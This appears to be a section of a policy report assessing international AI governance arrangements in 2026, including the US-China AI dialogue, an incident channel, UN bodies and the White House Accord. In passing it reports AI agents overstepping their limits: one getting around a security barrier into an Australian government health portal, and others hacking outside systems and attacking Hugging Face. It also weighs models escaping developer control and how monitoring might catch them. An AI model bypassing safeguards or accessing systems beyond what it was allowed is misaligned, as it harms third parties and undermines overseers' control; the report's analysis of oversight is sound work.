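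Scher and colleagues agree with Leicht that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. They argue that governments will need a finished text when it does, and that smaller steps can begin in the meantime. The two sides disagree mainly about how long the world can safely wait. Governments made the Iran deal seventy years after Hiroshima, when everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do. If the first unmistakable evidence that superintelligence is dangerous is a superintelligence that nobody can stop, it will be too late to negotiate. Leicht's approach therefore depends on a serious but survivable warning, and on governments treating it as a warning.

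The MIRI agreement, in its present form, is also poorly suited to being kept in reserve for a crisis. Its compute limit depends on knowing where the chips are, which requires inspectors, and the inspectors need the council to let them in. Leaders could adopt some parts overnight without the rest, such as advance notice of large training runs, a hotline between officials or asylum for whistleblowers, but a chip register would take longer. Scher and colleagues allow two years just to find the smallest clusters, so a government that wanted the option of a compute limit in a crisis would have to start counting chips beforehand.

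## What governments have set up so far

By December 2026, governments had set up a dialogue, a channel for warnings, a scientific panel and several voluntary forums. No international arrangement in place by then involved counting chips or limiting what anyone could train. The White House had also persuaded six companies to promise checks on their own models.

### Talks between the United States and China

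The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In Lima that November, their presidents confirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers let more than two years pass without another round of official talks.

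The United States and China had gone into the earlier talks with different aims. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialised way to manage AI risks. China seemed to treat AI more like climate change, where it had seen cooperation as a way to steady the whole relationship. A meeting held partly to improve relations can count as a success even if it settles nothing about AI.

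Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected meetings to begin within four to eight weeks and wanted the two countries to use them to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. According to Quartz (2026), the governments had still not settled the date, place or agenda in July, and China wanted technical rather than political talks. Officials finally discussed AI in September, during trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

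The formal agreement followed Xi's 23–25 September state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the White House's wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
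| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the new term. American official documents therefore use "super intelligence" for ordinary chatbots as well as for AI that would outperform people at everything, so a dialogue with that name need not deal with superintelligence at all.

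The dialogue's mandate is to exchange views, and neither text gives it a secretariat, a voting rule or the power to make decisions. It also leaves out chip export controls, the subject on which each government most wants something from the other. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they were not on the agenda. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought regular contact between officials might stop problems from escalating.

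### The channel for AI incidents

A US operation that nearly went wrong shows why such a channel could matter. In September 2026, CNN reported that US military analysts had used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. According to Huxiu, aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation.

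Huxiu suggests that this episode prompted the channel, because the CNN story appeared two days before Chinese and American negotiators met in New York. The evidence for this is thin. Neither government has connected the two events, and Trump and Xi had agreed to hold AI talks in May.

The channel also probably would not have helped. According to a CNN journalist quoted by CCTV News, the officer learned of the AI's role only when rechecking the report. Until then, nobody had reason to treat the case of the ship as an AI incident. An ordinary military hotline would have been more useful, and the Chinese text of September includes a promise of a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces.

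The channel is better suited to cases where a model escapes its developer's control and attacks computers abroad. Bessent wanted each country to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models caused serious trouble. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. According to Huxiu, the two sides had not agreed on who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. China did not want a threshold that the United States could define alone.

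Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what a working system would need. The governments would have to agree on:

- which events to report;
- how quickly to report them;
- what information to share;
- what follows if one side keeps quiet.

A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. In June 2026, according to CCTV News, an OpenAI agent collecting medical data met a security barrier, got around it and entered an Australian government health portal. OpenAI publicly apologised on 28 September. If a company takes weeks to tell its own government about an incident like this, a fast channel to Beijing won't get the warning there much sooner. The channel therefore needs both countries to have domestic reporting rules.

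Accounts differ on whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, whom CCTV News describes as global head of the Asia Society, said soon after the summit that he understood it was already running. But in November, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) described the channel as something the Shenzhen dialogue would create. Rudd may have been referring to informal contacts.

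### November and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to use the dialogue's next round to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese negotiators had told Yuyuan Tantian that they lacked time for specifics in September and planned to take them up in November.

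It is unclear whether that round took place as a separate meeting. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described it as due. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, described it as scheduled for November. If officials did meet, they have not published a shared test or definition of an incident. Abiri thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system, which would move the talks from exchanging views towards setting rules.

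Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC what they had agreed about military AI, according to a Reuters story that AsiaOne ran as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He worded the commitment in two ways, first that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and second that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

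The second version is much weaker. Suppose a general approves a campaign and an AI system then picks 500 targets. The second version permits this because a human was involved in launching the operation. The first might not, depending on what counts as being "involved".

The written record does not settle which version the leaders meant. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump wanted closer cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. It does not mention military decisions. According to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026), no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of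 military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The United States and China both confirmed the Lima commitment of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen commitment may cover far more, but the evidence for it is one official's television interview. A later American administration could deny that the commitment existed, and China has published nothing that would bind it.

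The two leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for their countries' overall relationship, and that plan could put the military commitment in writing. They were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

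### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. It summarises existing research on what AI can do and what could go wrong, which is roughly the job Ho and colleagues had proposed for a scientific commission. Its annual reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing any. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

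The panel's yearly reporting schedule is much faster than that of the IPCC's climate assessments. The panel has also commented on events between reports. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it warned on 21 September that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

But the panel cannot make companies or governments share information. A few companies hold the most informative evidence about how fast AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found useful from the version it made public, and the panel would have to work from that version. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI.

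The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting open to all UN members, with companies, researchers and campaigners also taking part. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026, alongside the UN's existing AI for Good conference, and the second for New York in 2027. At each meeting, the panel presents its findings, governments discuss them, and two co-chairs write a summary. The Geneva meeting therefore had no power to adopt rules. Like the panel, the Dialogue deals only with civilian AI.

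The General Assembly's opening week in September 2026 shows how far apart governments are. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws, gives this account:

- On Monday 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control.
- On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.
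- On Wednesday, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

Twenty-two countries are about a ninth of the UN's membership, and any limit would work only if the United States and China accepted it. Still, it is unusual for the heads of leading companies to ask the Security Council for common standards. Governments that wanted to respond could begin with testing, which the companies say they want and Bessent had put on the agenda with China.

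Aguirre welcomed the speeches but thought them insufficient. The statement asks every country to license AI companies before they develop or release a system, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and keep companies that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. A country could do most of this without a treaty. Excluding unsafe companies would resemble the trade penalty in Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, except that each country would apply its own standard. Exclusion from a market as large as the European Union's might change a company's behaviour, but a small country would probably just lose access to the product.

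### Organizations, institutes and summits

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China presented it as a way to share the benefits of AI, especially with developing countries, and to coordinate national strategies and technical standards. It most resembles the body that Ho and colleagues proposed for distributing access to AI. The proposal offers poorer countries something they want, which most plans for limits do not, but it includes no limits on training and no inspectors. A Chinese-led organization that sets standards could become the lenient rival certifier that would weaken a scheme like the IAIO, though it might equally become a place where China accepts common rules.

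The network of national AI safety institutes is the most technical of the existing arrangements. Ten founding members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "safety", as do the current names of the British and American institutes.

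Members of the international network of AI safety institutes have tested the same models together to see whether their results agree. One exercise compared how models behaved in different languages, and another tested AI agents. Two countries cannot enforce a common standard if their laboratories get different results from the same model. But the network has no authority over developers, and its institutes can currently only publish findings and advise their governments. Under the proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty, such institutes would set compute thresholds and decide when a model posed an unacceptable risk.

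The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. Parties must make sure uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They report to a conference of the parties on what they have done.

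This treaty addresses a different problem from superintelligence. It has no compute threshold and no test of a model's abilities, so a government could ratify it and still let a company train a model of any size. Parties must deal with the risks from private companies, but they can choose how. They need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence.

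The AI summits have included the United States and China from the start. Both were among the 28 countries that acknowledged at the first summit, held by Britain at Bletchley Park in 2023, that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The latest, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused more on spreading the benefits of AI and ended with a voluntary declaration that both countries endorsed. During that summit, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Wide support for such a declaration is therefore weak evidence of support for limits on AI.

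### The White House Accord

The most detailed promises of 2026 came from companies. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six American firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The firms were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack other systems.
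2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

If a model breaks out of its test environment, the monitoring team should notice. If it doesn't, the internal checkers or the outside auditor may discover that the monitoring failed. Each can report to the board committee, which makes it harder for an executive who wants to release the model on time to bury the problem. That was a realistic worry. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution"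 crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

However, none of the reports go beyond the company's own board. The four layers do not require anyone to tell the government, so they would not supply the warnings needed for a channel to China. They also do not require the board to stop a training run. Directors who learn that a model is dangerous would have to weigh that finding against the risk of falling behind a rival, much as governments do.

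The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks described it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

An international agreement could still build on it. Governments would first have to define which models count as "frontier", perhaps by training compute. They could then require the outside audit by law, agree on what auditors must test, and have the results sent to a national regulator. If China required the same of its companies, each country would have a regulator whose work an international body could examine, which is how the IAIO would operate. The hardest part would be getting the United States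 to make the promised audit a legal requirement.

### What employees asked for and what governments answered

*Pacing the Frontier*, an appeal by AI company employees for international work on tools to slow development, had more than 1,100 signatures when it was published on 28 July 2026. The request is modest because it commits nobody to slowing down. A government that doubted the danger could still pay for verification research to have the option later. Sharing model-testing methods with China would meet a small part of the request, but neither side would learn how many chips the other had or what those chips were being used for.

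The US government has said that it doesn't want international limits. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for cooperation on safety. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that the two had split in the same way in September. Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

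China has used more welcoming language but offered few specifics. In Washington, Xi said that the two countries should draw on their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and should jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). A call for human control commits a government to little when nobody has defined the term. Neither of the Chinese summit accounts contains an offer to cap training, admit inspectors or disclose data centers. American resistance explains why the talks contain no limits, but that doesn't mean China would accept any.

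### The arrangements against the six questions

The table applies the six questions for a usable design to each arrangement. The answers for the World AI Cooperation Organization describe the 2025 proposal.

| | What it restricts | Who decides | Checks | After a breach | Reason to join | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and channel | Nothing; "incident" has no agreed definition | Both governments | None | Nothing specified | Fewer misunderstandings, earlier warnings | No date |
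| Shenzhen understanding | Military action without human involvement; scope unclear | Each government | None | Nothing specified | Low cost, less risk of accidental war | No date |
| UN scientific panel | Nothing | The panel writes its own reports | None | Not applicable | Shared evidence | Members serve three years |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nothing | Co-chairs summarise | None | Not applicable | A voice for every country | Meets yearly |
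| World AI Cooperation Organization | Nothing | Not settled | None | Nothing specified | Access to technology | Not settled |
| Safety institute network | Nothing | Each institute | Joint tests of models | No power to act | Shared methods | No date |
| Council of Europe convention | Uses of AI that violate rights; no compute limit | Each party, within the treaty | National oversight and reports | Consultation between parties | Common legal standards | Any party may withdraw |
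| AI summits | Nothing | Participants, by declaration | None | Nothing specified | Influence and publicity | Each host chooses whether to continue |
| White House Accord | Unsafe conduct, with no number | Companies and their boards | Internal and outside audits | Board should see that the company fixes it | Goodwill, and perhaps avoiding regulation | May give way to law |

On one reading, arms control began this way too. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. In 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The first agreements limiting their missiles followed eight months later. Officials who had learned to exchange warnings and technical facts were better prepared to negotiate limits. On this view,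 the AI dialogue has made a normal start, and a later treaty could use the joint testing and the accord's audits.

The other interpretation is that governments have agreed to talk because talking restricts nobody. The Geneva meeting of 2024 was also supposed to begin a dialogue, but no talks followed for two years. The companies kept training larger models during that time, and the American government now opposes the kind of rule that the talks would have to produce. The nuclear comparison is also too favorable, because governments had been negotiating a test ban for years before the hotline existed, and no comparable negotiation on training limits is under way.

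The second reading describes the arrangements of December 2026 more accurately, though the first could still turn out to be right about where they lead. The incident channel offers an early test. The 1971 agreement required each side to report specific events. If the United States and China did the same for AI incidents, with a deadline and an office on each side to receive the warning, they would have accepted their first specific obligation to each other on AI, and they could do it without counting chips.
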